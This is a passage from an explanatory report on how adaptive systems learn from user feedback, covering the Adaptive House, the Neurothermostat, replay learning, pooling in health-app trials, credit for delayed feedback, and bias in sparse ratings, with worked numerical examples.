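|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 0 | 0.346 | 0.518 | 0.691 |
| 1 | Off, rejected | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.518 | 0.691 |
| 2 | Off, rejected | 0.510 | 0.346 | 0.518 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 6, rejected | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.518 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 9, rejected | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 12, accepted | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.691 |

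The resident makes four corrections. If each complaint changed only the level that the controller had tried, the sequence would be off, off, 6, off, 9, 6, off and then 12, with seven corrections. The resident would find the room dark four times, including twice after the controller had first turned the light on.

Even four corrections are more than necessary, because the resident turned the light to 12 on the first evening. In the scenario Mozer describes, the controller responds to somebody turning the light up but ignores the level they chose, and instead starts from the lowest level and works up. The aircraft cabin in the second section wasted corrections in a similar way. Starting low has a purpose here, because a person who turns the light to full out of habit might be just as happy with level 6, and a controller that copied them would never try it.

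The arithmetic also has a flaw when the resident wants full light. The estimate for "off" includes the complaint but not the electricity the lamp uses after the resident switches it on, so it can never exceed 1 cent. Full light costs more than that in any stay longer than about two hours and 20 minutes, so the controller would choose "off" every time. Including the electricity used after the override would fix this, because "off" would then cost a cent more than the setting the resident wanted.

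### Occasionally trying a dimmer light

If residents don't complain about a setting, the controller has no reason to change it, even though they may be using more electricity than they need. ACHE therefore occasionally set the light below the level it estimated to be best, which Mozer calls "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody turned the light up, ACHE lowered its estimate of the cost of that level, and after enough tests that level could become the preferred setting.

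In the 15-minute example, level 12 costs 0.086 cents and level 9 costs 0.065. After one complaint, the estimate for level 9 rises by 0.3 cents to 0.365. Each test without a complaint removes 30 per cent of what remains of that increase, so it takes eight such tests before level 9 looks cheaper again. If the controller runs a test on one visit in 20, eight tests take about 160 visits.

The caution makes sense at these prices. Level 9 saves about 0.02 cents per visit, so one complaint cancels the savings from 46 visits. However, the controller treats silence as acceptance, so if a resident finds the room gloomy but can't be bothered to get up, it will gradually learn to keep the room that way.

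### Two seconds of warning

People expect a light to be on when they enter a room. Sensors, software and the signal to the lamp all take time, so a controller that waits until someone has entered leaves them briefly in the dark. ACHE used a neural network, called the anticipator, to predict which rooms would become occupied within the next two seconds.

Four times a second, the network received 107 numbers describing movement, doors and sound over the last few seconds, which rooms were occupied and for how long, and the time of day. For each of eight zones, usually single rooms, it estimated the probability that the zone, if empty, was about to become occupied. In *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, an interview in the university newsletter CU Connections, Mozer says that when somebody got up from the living-room couch to go to bed, the lights would come on along the way.

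Nobody had to label the training data for the network that predicted when someone would enter a room. If a person entered and the network hadn't predicted it, the occupancy tracker recorded a miss, and the sensor readings from the previous two seconds became eight examples of a person approaching. If the network predicted an entry and nobody came, the false alarm became a counterexample. ACHE retrained the network after every 200 new examples.

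The system was also charged for each light that should have been on and wasn't, and for each light that came on when nobody entered. Both charges were 0.1 cents in the slides and 1 cent in the published chapters. Because the charges are equal, turning a light on early lowers the expected total whenever the network's estimated chance of an entry is above 50%, ignoring the cost of electricity. At night, with someone asleep in the room, the charge should be much higher for a false alarm than for a missed light.

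### What happened in the house

Mozer and Miller report 24 days of use. The energy cost per event fell fairly steadily, but the discomfort cost fluctuated, partly because a programming error assigned some costs to the wrong decisions. They corrected the error near event 1,700 and continued training without restarting, and both costs then settled at a low level.

The recovery is plausible, since at a learning rate of 0.3, ten further updates reduce an error in an entry to less than 3 per cent of its original size. But the fix came in the middle of a short experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the fix. The slides plot a longer record of about three months and roughly 8,000 events, which also covers only seven in the evening to seven in the morning. Neither record compares ACHE with ordinary switches or a simpler controller, so, as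 with the tinted glasses, learning may not explain the whole improvement.

To the residents, the system sometimes appeared to forget. Someone could correct a lamp several times, find it right the next evening, and then find it wrong again. Often the table still held the corrections, but the state had changed. With a little more daylight, or a different pattern of movement through the house, the controller used another row, which those corrections had not changed. The residents couldn't see the rows, so to them it was the same lamp in the same room. Brenon and colleagues, who call the house the most famous work of its kind, later replaced the table with the image network described in the previous section.

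Mozer judged ACHE "on balance a win", even as a prototype. He built the system, though, and few other users would have been so patient with it. Still, according to the slides, living with it every day was critical for evaluating it, because it forced the researchers to solve problems that a demonstration could have avoided, such as how the house should behave on the first day.

Other practical lessons on the slides are to use more sensors, keep the interface out of sight, and explicitly recognise what people are doing, which ACHE only guessed at. Another is to give residents information, such as what it will cost to turn up the thermostat. The last lesson is "mutual adaptation", meaning that the residents adjust to the house while it adjusts to them. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the controller's choices don't affect behaviour. Mozer kept the system running until a lightning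 storm destroyed most of the electronics.

### The same house, but with heating

Heating needed a different method, because running the furnace affects the temperature for hours. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, describe a controller that considers possible on-off sequences for the furnace over the next two hours. Every ten minutes, it predicts the indoor temperature and the chance that someone will be home, picks the sequence with the lowest expected cost, and carries out only the first step before planning again.

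The cost again combines energy with discomfort, which the paper calls "misery". Misery is zero when the house is empty or the temperature is within one degree of the preferred 22.5 degrees. Beyond that, it grows with the square of the gap. The researchers convert misery to dollars by estimating how much work a person earning 28 dollars an hour would lose in a cold house. At the lower of their two settings, an hour at 18 degrees costs about 57 cents, compared with about 71 cents for running the furnace for an hour.

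They tested the controller in simulation, with eight months of real records of when the single resident was at home. After training on five months, they tested it on the next, and repeated this for three different periods. The three rival policies were a constant 22.5 degrees, a thermostat that dropped to 18 whenever the house was empty, and one that followed the resident's average departure and return times for each day of the week. The figures are the average cost per day:

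| Policy | Comfort weighted lightly | Comfort weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Lower when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Average daily schedule | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The Neurothermostat cost about 10 per cent less than the best rival in both columns. The fixed-schedule thermostat, the kind that people buy, did worst because it heated the house for an average day that the resident rarely followed. Mozer and colleagues found that even an irregular schedule has enough of a pattern to be useful. For example, someone who is out at three in the morning is unlikely to be home by four.

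These savings combine money and comfort, so they don't show how much the heating bill would fall. The simulation also gave the controller perfect knowledge of how the house warmed up and how the resident felt about temperature, and it kept the outdoor temperature at freezing. The preferred temperature never changed, so the controller learned only the resident's timetable, not their taste, and its advantage came from predicting when someone would be home.

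An earlier set of slides, *The Adaptive House*, ends with the question of whether such a complex system is worthwhile or whether a few simple rules would do 99 per cent of the job. For heating, the simulation suggests that prediction beats simple rules by a useful margin. Mozer and colleagues published no such comparison for lighting, the part that learned from people's corrections. Other groups have since tested learning controllers in occupied buildings. One at UT Austin tried a lighting controller called LightLearn in five offices. In the home-heating trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), learning saved energy with a modest loss of comfort.

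## When feedback is rare or late

In the Adaptive House, a resident who disliked the light could immediately press a switch. The controller made a decision only when something relevant happened, so it was usually clear which decision the press was about. Many systems have neither advantage. Users of Meta's chat assistant put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of messages. Someone who uses an app to exercise more may wait months to find out whether it is working.

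### Replaying past events

An ordinary learner uses each reaction only once, which wastes information when reactions are scarce. In the empty house from the first section, preheating at five o'clock incurs a 1-point penalty for electricity, and the resident comes home at six to a warm room, which they rate 8. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the step size α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the first day the system happens to preheat. At five it receives −1 and lowers its estimate for preheating to −0.5. At six, the rating raises its estimate for the warm room to 4. The next day it leaves the heater off, because the rating hasn't yet raised the estimate for preheating, which is still below the estimate of 0 for "off".

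Replaying the first day overnight fixes this. The five o'clock decision now leads to a room worth 4, so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and the estimate for preheating rises from −0.5 to 1.05. The system preheats the next day without needing another rating. With more replays, the estimate approaches its true value of 6.2.

The standard algorithm for this is Dyna-Q, which goes back to work by Richard Sutton in 1990. Its first four steps are the ordinary learning loop, and the last two are new:

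1. Observe the current situation.
2. Choose an action.
3. Carry it out, and record the reward and the situation that follows.
4. Update the estimate for that action.
5. Update a model of the world, which predicts the reward and the next situation for each action.
6. Pick a past situation and an action taken in it, use the model to predict what would follow, and update the estimate as if this had just happened. Repeat this step k times.

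*Reinforcement Learning of Context Models for a Ubiquitous Personal Assistant* (Zaidenberg, Reignier and Crowley, 2008) adapts Dyna-Q for an office assistant that can display a message or read it aloud, send an email, lock or unlock the computer screen, pause or restart the music, or do nothing. The assistant stores the user's reactions in a database and, unlike standard Dyna-Q, updates its estimates only in simulated runs in the background, so that its behaviour doesn't change too often and surprise the user.

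The assistant's model of the world has two parts. The first is a list of rules with probabilities, for example that locking the screen leaves it locked. When an observed event fits a rule, the program raises that rule's probability. When no rule fits, it adds a new one with a low probability and lowers the probabilities of competing rules. The second part stores a reward for each action in each situation, and each new reaction moves the stored reward 30 per cent of the way towards that reaction's value. Zaidenberg and colleagues used common sense to fill in both parts beforehand, so that the assistant would behave sensibly on its first day.

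Replay depends on an accurate model. If the model is wrong, the assistant practises its mistakes. The model also describes the user, so when the user's habits change, the assistant keeps practising with the old ones until the model is updated. Replay also can't supply an opinion that the user never gave. If the user has never reacted to music during a meeting, simulating more meetings won't reveal whether they mind it.

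The first test took place entirely in simulation. The assistant had to lock the screen and pause the music when a user left the office, then undo both when the user returned. It chose among nine combinations of actions and received 75 points if both parts were right, −25 if one was wrong and −50 if both were wrong. Although it began with a good model of the world, one of its three decisions was still wrong after more than 1,000 simulated choices. Further practice corrected it. Learning was slow for such a small task, but it took only computing time, whereas without a model a real person would have had to leave and return to the office repeatedly.

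### Merging similar situations

The office assistant's description of a situation could include who had entered the room, or the sender and subject of an email. If these details were kept, every visitor and every email would create a new situation with no feedback. Zaidenberg and colleagues replaced them with wildcards, so "Mr Smith entered the office" became "someone entered the office", and one reaction covered every visitor. The assistant started with these merged situations and split them later. Karami and colleagues' simulated home, described earlier, also used wildcards, but only after the learner had worked out which facts mattered.

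Suppose the user gives +50 when the assistant announces an email from the boss and −50 when it announces a newsletter. The merged entry falls somewhere in between. The plan was to search the history for conflicts like this and give the boss a separate entry. That takes at least two reactions that disagree, which may be weeks apart when feedback is rare, and they may disagree only because the user was in a worse mood the second time. Until the entry is split, the assistant treats all senders alike, so a complaint about one newsletter can stop it from announcing the boss's emails too.

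Two years later, Zaidenberg, Reignier and Mandran (2010), in *Learning User Preferences in Ubiquitous Systems*, tested a prototype of the assistant. An experimenter played the user, created events through a graphical interface and rewarded the assistant's actions. The same person then graded the learned behaviour by marking whether they agreed with each action. The assistant learned quickly when it met new situations, in phases 1 to 20 and 65 to 110 of the test, and its behaviour stayed stable between those phases.

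This is weak evidence that real users would be satisfied. One person supplied both the rewards and the grades, and the assistant wasn't compared with a version without replay or merging. It would also still need splitting "eventually". In the same paper's interviews, which a later section covers, people wanted training to take one to three weeks, but the graph is marked in phases, so it doesn't show whether the assistant could learn in that time.

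### Borrowing from other users

A new user has given no feedback, but earlier users may have given plenty. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

estimate = (n × user's own average + m × group average) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of ratings from this user, and m is the number of personal ratings the group average counts as. Suppose other residents give 22 degrees an average rating of 8, m is 4, and the new resident has rated that temperature twice, averaging 3. The estimate is (2 × 3 + 4 × 8) / 6, or about 6.3. After 20 ratings with the same average, the estimate is about 3.8, and the group average has little effect.

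Statisticians call this partial pooling. Full pooling fits one model to everybody's data. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that pooling makes early decisions less erratic but pulls them towards what suits the average person. Both kinds of pooling assume that users are similar enough for the group to be a useful guide.

A dental-health trial in Los Angeles used full pooling. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's app, Oralytics, which is for people at risk of dental disease. The trial enrolled 79 people from university dental clinics between September 2023 and July 2024 and gave them electric toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, before each person's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send an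 encouraging message, so each person supplied data on only 140 decisions.

The state included the time of day, the quality of the person's brushing over the past week, how many messages they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was based on brushing quality, measured in seconds, with an adjustment for the later effects of sending a message. Unlike most systems in this report, Oralytics was designed to improve brushing rather than to gain the user's approval, so a user could brush well and still hate the messages.

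The algorithm was a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling, which explores according to how uncertain the system is. It kept a range of plausible values for how much a message would help in the current situation. The more of that range lay above zero, the more likely it was to send the message. Every Sunday, it updated one shared model with the data from all participants.

An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven people, which left 72. Trella and colleagues used the remaining data to build a simulation of the trial and ran it 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with a separate model for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the gain is tiny. The participant at the 25th percentile did about as well either way, so the better argument for pooling here is that it did no harm, even though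 people differed.

They also checked whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial with messages that had no effect in that situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. Three of the results show why this check is needed:

- In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app, the algorithm learned that a message helped.
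- In the morning, for people who had brushed almost ideally, received more messages and opened the app, it learned that a message didn't help.
- In the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, received more messages and not opened the app, its estimate rose over the trial in a way that looked like learning. The simulations with no real effect produced much the same pattern, so this was probably chance.

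The paper leaves the main health analysis to later work, so it doesn't show whether people brushed better because of the app. It also describes problems with running the system outside a laboratory. The learning service failed in November, affecting 23 people, and again in January, affecting 24. Their phones kept using a stored schedule, because the system prepared a 70-day plan for each person every morning in case of such a failure.

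Data from earlier users can also provide a starting point that each person's own data gradually overrides. Gazi and colleagues describe this approach in the second trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. Its designers based the algorithm's starting estimates on a first trial with healthy, sedentary adults, although the new participants had raised blood pressure. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the same approach for a forthcoming trial, with starting estimates based on data from cardiac rehabilitation patients.

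### Asking a question that matters

A system that lacks feedback can ask for it, but users will answer only a limited number of questions. Zaidenberg and colleagues kept the option of asking the user but did not describe how the assistant would choose a question.

One principle is to ask only where the answer could change the decision. Suppose the heater normally sets 20 degrees, which the resident rates 7. It has never tried 18 or 16. It expects the resident to rate 18 either 9 or 3, with equal chances, and 16 either 6 or 0. It is equally unsure about both settings, but there is no point in asking about 16, since even a 6 would be worse than what the resident has now. A question about 18 has an even chance of finding something better:

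value of asking = (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7) − 7 = 1 point per evening

The brackets include the 7 because the heater would stay at 20 if the answer were 3. Asking the question would gain about 30 points over a month, which probably justifies one interruption.

The calculation assumes that the heater's model of the possible answers is realistic and that the resident can answer accurately. A resident who has never spent an evening at 18 degrees may guess wrong, so trying it for an evening would be more reliable than asking.

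### One judgement for each task

Assistants that write reports or edit spreadsheets get especially little feedback. The user looks at the result, perhaps comments on it, and moves on. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model can learn when it attempts each task once and gets one judgement on that attempt.

If the user gives a report 4 out of 10, the model learns that the report was poor but has no better one to learn from. Even if the user gives it 8, there may have been an easy way to reach 10. Tan and colleagues call this an exploration bottleneck. During ordinary training, a model can attempt the same task many times and compare the scores, but few users would rate eight versions of one report.

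Their method saves a copy of the user's files before starting a task. Once the user has judged the result, the model privately makes seven more attempts, each in a separate copy of the files and without seeing the feedback. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, and writes a marking scheme that covers what the user found wrong or missing. It marks each new attempt against this scheme three times and keeps the middle score. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

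The user's own score stays out of that average because the model gives higher scores than the user does for equally good work. Suppose the user gave the first attempt 0.6, and the model gave seven equally good attempts 0.8. If all eight scores went into one group, the first attempt would look worse than the rest, and training would push the model away from it. When the model's seven scores are compared only with each other, any inflation that is the same for every attempt cancels out.

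Errors in the self-score that differ between attempts don't cancel, and Tan and colleagues prove how large they can be before extra attempts are no longer guaranteed to help. Suppose a single attempt falls 0.4 short of the best possible score on average, and the best of seven falls 0.2 short. Picking the attempt with the highest self-score is then guaranteed to beat a single attempt on average, as long as these errors stay below 0.1, half the 0.2 improvement.

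They tested the method on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, using the small model Gemma4-E4B-IT. The table compares it with two alternatives, one that stores successful past cases as examples and one that trains only on the judged attempts. Gains during use are relative to the untrained model on the same tasks. The last two columns give average scores on 200 unseen tasks of each kind.

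| Method | Gain during use, research | Gain during use, office | Unseen research tasks | Unseen office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 0 | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored examples | +2.5 | +0.9 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Judged attempts only | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Extra self-scored attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The extra attempts helped most during use. On unseen research tasks, training on the judged attempts alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement. On unseen office tasks, the lead over stored examples was only 1.2 points.

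The user in these tests was another language model, which checked the work against a hidden list of requirements and gave a score and a comment every time. Real users rarely give such thorough feedback. In a short test, the method still beat both the untrained model and a version that ignored the feedback, even when 80 per cent of the feedback was misleading, the highest rate tested. Tan and colleagues explain that the marking scheme also draws on the task and the finished work. This makes the method robust, but suggests that some of the benefit comes from the model inspecting its own first attempt rather than from the user's opinion.

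The method also needs tasks that can restart from a saved copy. Tasks that edit files can do this, but a heating system can't repeat the same evening at seven different temperatures. It would have to simulate the evening using a model of the house and the resident, as Dyna-Q does with a model of its environment.

### Which action was the praise for?

Feedback that arrives late creates a different difficulty, because the system has usually done something else in the meantime. TAMER, the method from the second section that learns to predict a trainer's key presses, handles delays of about a second. It treats the delay as random, with a known distribution, and gives each recent action credit equal to the probability that the press was meant for it:

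credit = probability that the delay lies between (press time − end of action) and (press time − start of action)

According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), research on how long people take to respond in visual search tasks inspired the shape of the delay distribution. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which follows Knox and Stone's instructions, uses a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If 0.28 is the scale in seconds, the most likely delay is 0.28 seconds and the average is 0.56 seconds.

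Suppose a robot spends half a second reaching for a cup and half a second gripping it, then starts to lift it. Its owner presses the approval key 0.2 seconds into the lift.

| Action | When it happened | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | From 0.2 seconds before the press | 16% |
| Grip | 0.7 to 0.2 seconds before | 55% |
| Reach | 1.2 to 0.7 seconds before | 21% |
| Anything earlier | More than 1.2 seconds before | 7% |

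The latest action gets little credit, because few people could have reacted to it so fast.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes two ways to use these weights. One splits the feedback, so a press worth +1 counts as 0.55 for the grip, and the system adds up each action's shares across presses. The other compares the press with a weighted sum of the predictions for all the recent actions, then corrects each prediction in proportion to its weight. If every prediction starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the prediction for the grip rises by about 0.28 and the one for the lift by 0.08. One press leaves much doubt about which action the owner liked, but over many presses after different sequences of actions, the actions that people actually praise collect the most credit.

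The rule depends on the trainer watching and reacting promptly. If a resident complains at breakfast that the bedroom was too hot, a delay distribution measured in fractions of a second would assign the complaint to whatever the house had just done, rather than to how it controlled the bedroom temperature hours earlier.

### What it costs to wait

Even if every late rating comes with a note of which decision it concerns, the system has to keep acting while it waits. Theorists measure the resulting loss as regret, the total reward the best fixed choice would have earned minus the total the learner earned. Suppose the resident would rate 18 degrees a 9, 20 degrees a 5 and 22 degrees a 2. Each evening at 20 adds 4 points of regret, each evening at 22 adds 7, and an evening at 18 adds none. As a good learner settles on 18, its regret grows more and more slowly. As Gazi and colleagues point out,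 nobody can measure true regret in a real deployment, because that would require knowing the best policy.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay adds. For a stochastic bandit, in which each action's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average, they proved that:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over actions of (gap × most ratings outstanding)

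The gap is how far the action falls short of the best one, and the last term is the largest number of ratings for that action outstanding at any one time. If ratings arrive five evenings late, at most five can be outstanding for each setting, so the delay adds no more than 5 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 55 points. This limit is the same after 100 evenings and after 10,000. The delay therefore matters little to a learner that runs for years, but one that runs for only a few weeks may spend most of that time waiting for ratings.

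One of their methods wraps around an ordinary bandit algorithm. It keeps a queue of ratings for each action, and when the algorithm picks an action, the wrapper supplies the next rating from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the wrapper repeats the action until a rating arrives. In theory, this repetition adds only a small, fixed loss, but the resident could spend several evenings in a room that is too hot before the first complaint arrives. Another of their methods uses the ratings that have arrived so far and keeps choosing a setting every evening, with a similar guarantee.

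Joulani and colleagues' bound on regret is worse when rewards can follow any sequence instead of having a fixed average. Delay then multiplies the bound instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of choices, a delay of five steps multiplies the bound by about 2.4. They didn't prove that this penalty is unavoidable for bandits. A person whose tastes change slowly probably falls between the two cases.

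The penalty for delay is also fixed only if every rating eventually arrives and the delay is unrelated to the rating. Household feedback may break both conditions. People who are cold complain at once, while people who are comfortable may mention it a week later or never. A system that learns only from the ratings that have arrived would then underrate every setting, especially those that please people only some of the time.

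### Acting on early signs

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. An exercise app may aim for better heart health after six months, but it has to decide this afternoon whether to suggest a walk. Gazi and colleagues describe methods that predict the slow outcome from earlier ones and use the prediction as the reward.

Suppose that, in data from past users, 60 per cent of those who took at least three walks in their first week were still active after six months, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The system can then give a new user who takes three walks in the first week a score of 0.6 and learn from that score immediately, without waiting six months for the outcome.

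The prediction is safe only if the system's actions affect the slow outcome through the early sign. Ten reminders a day might well lead a user to take three walks in the first week and delete the app in the second. The early sign would improve while the slow outcome got worse, and a system that maximised the prediction would send even more reminders. Some methods reduce this risk by combining the early signs with the slow outcomes as they become available, but the first of these outcomes still arrive months after the system has started acting on the predictions.

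HeartSteps and Oralytics both use a modest version of this idea. In the second and third HeartSteps trials, the reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision, plus an estimate of how the decision would affect later activity. The designers calculated that estimate once, from the first trial's data, because a model of long-term effects learned from one person's data would have been too unreliable. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward for Oralytics that balances good brushing against the burden of receiving messages. These rewards let a simple bandit take some account of the future, but the bandit cannot correct a wrong estimate of later effects from its own experience.

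### The next reply as a clue

A long conversation with a software agent may produce one clear result at the end. For example, a customer may ask a phone company's agent to restore mobile data and learn only after 20 messages whether it worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every step the same credit for that result, including any mistakes the agent later repaired.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (August 2026) used the customer's replies to tell the agent's steps apart. Their method scores each reply +1 if the customer confirms something, provides information the agent asked for or closes the conversation. It scores −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. The score applies only to what the agent did since the customer's previous message.

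During training, the agent attempts each task several times. The method compares the scores at the same point in the different conversations, so a reply counts as good only if it is better than the others at that stage. It then adds this to the credit for the final result:

credit for a step = credit for the result + 0.5 × credit for the reply

If four attempts all fail, the result gives no reason to prefer any of them. But if the customer's second reply scored +1 in two of the conversations and −1 in the other two, the agent can still learn which opening worked better. Ties in the final result are common. In 39 per cent of the groups for the smaller of two models, and 31 per cent for the larger, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

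Zhao and colleagues trained both models on airline and retail tasks and tested them on nine sets of customer-service tasks. Compared with training on the final result alone, the average success rate rose from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for the larger. In a single run with the smaller model, scoring the replies at random or matching each one to the wrong step removed the gain.

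Most of the improvement came from the two telecom sets. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 per cent on one and from 50.6 to 82.7 per cent on the other, while the remaining seven sets gained less than half a point on average. Results on two of the three retail sets got worse, with one falling from 69.0 to 62.3 per cent. The smaller model also did worse on one retail set, falling from 52.2 to 43.8 per cent, and did not improve on banking. In a separate test of working with a user on shared documents, both models completed slightly fewer travel plans.

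Zhao and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies help when the customer can see the effect of the agent's last action. In the telecom tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report whether the data connection came back. In a retail task, the agent may change an order in a database, and the customer can't tell whether it followed the shop's rules, so a satisfied reply shows only that the agent sounded convincing.

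A language model simulated the customers and attached a private label, such as "confirm" or "change mind", to each reply. Real customers don't label their messages, so a working system would have to infer the labels from the text. Some labels also lower the agent's credit unfairly. If a customer decides halfway through to fly on Friday instead of Thursday, the agent gets less credit for its last step, however well it handled that step.

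## When feedback is noisy, biased or changing

Even prompt, plentiful feedback can mislead. People press the wrong button or answer the same question differently on different days, but averaging enough ratings cancels out these errors. Some opinions also reach the system more often than others, and then more ratings only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Tastes change too, so a system that averages all its ratings may follow preferences the user no longer has.

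### Slips

Suppose a resident approves of 18 degrees on 80 per cent of evenings and of 22 degrees on 30 per cent, but presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time. The system then records approval at this rate:

observed approval = (1 − e) × true approval + e × (1 − true approval)

With e at 0.3, the two rates become 62 and 42 per cent. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20 because the errors multiply any gap by (1 − 2e), which here is 0.4. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to one over its square, so the system needs about 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 times as many. But 18 degrees still comes out ahead, as it will whenever e is below 0.5 and the same for both settings.

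People are inconsistent even within a few minutes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chat models side by side, then scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked all four. The scores and the ranking agreed on the favourite in 68.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Some disagreements were probably near-ties, which do little harm. People's stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time.

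A system can allow for mistaken answers by treating each answer as evidence instead of fact. *An intelligent lighting system* (2016), from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a system that offers a light level, which the user can call "too bright" or "too dark". The system treats silence as satisfaction. It models every answer as probabilistic, which allows for the same person answering differently at the same level, and it aims to find the preferred level with few interventions.

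In an invented example of such a model, the user's preferred brightness is equally likely to be 6, 9 or 12. The system tries 9, and the user answers "too bright". The chances of that answer are 60 per cent for a person who prefers 6, 10 per cent for one who prefers 9, and 5 per cent for one who prefers 12. The next evening the system tries 6, and the user answers "too dark", for which the chances are 10, 60 and 80 per cent respectively.

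| | Prefers 6 | Prefers 9 | Prefers 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After "too bright" at 9 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| After "too dark" at 6 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

A system that took both answers literally would have ruled out all three levels. This one is merely uncertain again, and can keep asking.

### Complaints that never arrive

Suppose a system chooses between bright and dim light. Bright light bothers 20 per cent of users, and dim light bothers 40 per cent. But bright light is hard to ignore, so 60 per cent of the people it bothers complain. Dim light is easier to put up with, and only 10 per cent of the people it bothers complain.

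- Bright light: 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 per cent of users complain.
- Dim light: 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent of users complain.

A system that counts complaints will choose dim light, even though twice as many people dislike it. Data from a million users would give more precise estimates of the same two percentages.

Voluntary ratings have the same fault. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a two-point scale on which half the raters would give a 1 and half a 2, so the true average is 1.5. If everyone with a 1 posts it, and people with a 2 post it with probability q, the average settles at (1 + 2q) / (1 + q). When q is 0.2, that is 1.17, however many people take part.

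Treating silence as approval, as the Adaptive House did, makes the problem worse, because some unhappy people don't bother to complain and others haven't noticed anything wrong. If a heater warms an empty house all afternoon, nobody complains until they see the bill.

Usually nobody knows how often each group complains. A designer who did know could recover the true figures of 20 and 40 per cent by dividing 12 per cent by 0.6 and 4 per cent by 0.1.

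Another remedy is to ask users at random moments. With a hundred answers for each kind of light, about 20 people would dislike the bright one and 40 the dim one, and the system would almost always rank the two correctly. But each question interrupts the user, who can ignore it. If 60 per cent of the dissatisfied users answer and 40 per cent of the satisfied ones, the recorded dislike is 27 per cent for bright light and 50 per cent for dim. Both figures are too high, but the ranking is still correct because willingness to answer no longer depends on which light the person had. Asking still won't uncover a fault that the user hasn't noticed.

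Guo and colleagues try to avoid asking extra questions. Their method assumes that the designer knows only q, the lowest response rate for any rating. When there are many ratings and nobody knows how many people stayed silent, it computes two averages and takes their midpoint as the estimate. One average counts only a fraction q of the high ratings, as if the missing ratings were low, and the other does the reverse. With 60 thumbs-up, 40 thumbs-down and a q of 0.5, the averages are 43 and 75 per cent approval, and the midpoint is 59. With a q of 0.02, which is closer to how rarely people rate chat assistants, the averages are 3 and 99 per cent, and the midpoint is about 50, as it would be for almost any mix of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

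Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, model who responds. Their program sorts conversations by topic, then estimates the quality of the answers and the response rates for each topic, with topics that have little feedback borrowing from the rest. The obstacle is that very different situations produce the same thumbs. Suppose 1,000 answers get 12 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down. Each row of this table would produce exactly that:

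| Good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 3% |
| 60% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 18% |

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their program on a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They treated those scores as the truth and simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. When the program started with rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, it was wrong by 4 to 13 points. Without those estimates, it was wrong by 22 to 33 points, little better than the plain average.

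They write that an operator can get the necessary knowledge from any feedback channel. That looks too optimistic, since all three rows of the table have the same thumbs-up rate and the same ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. The operator needs information from outside the channel to tell the rows apart. Asking a few random questions would be one way to get it.

### The quarrel over chat feedback

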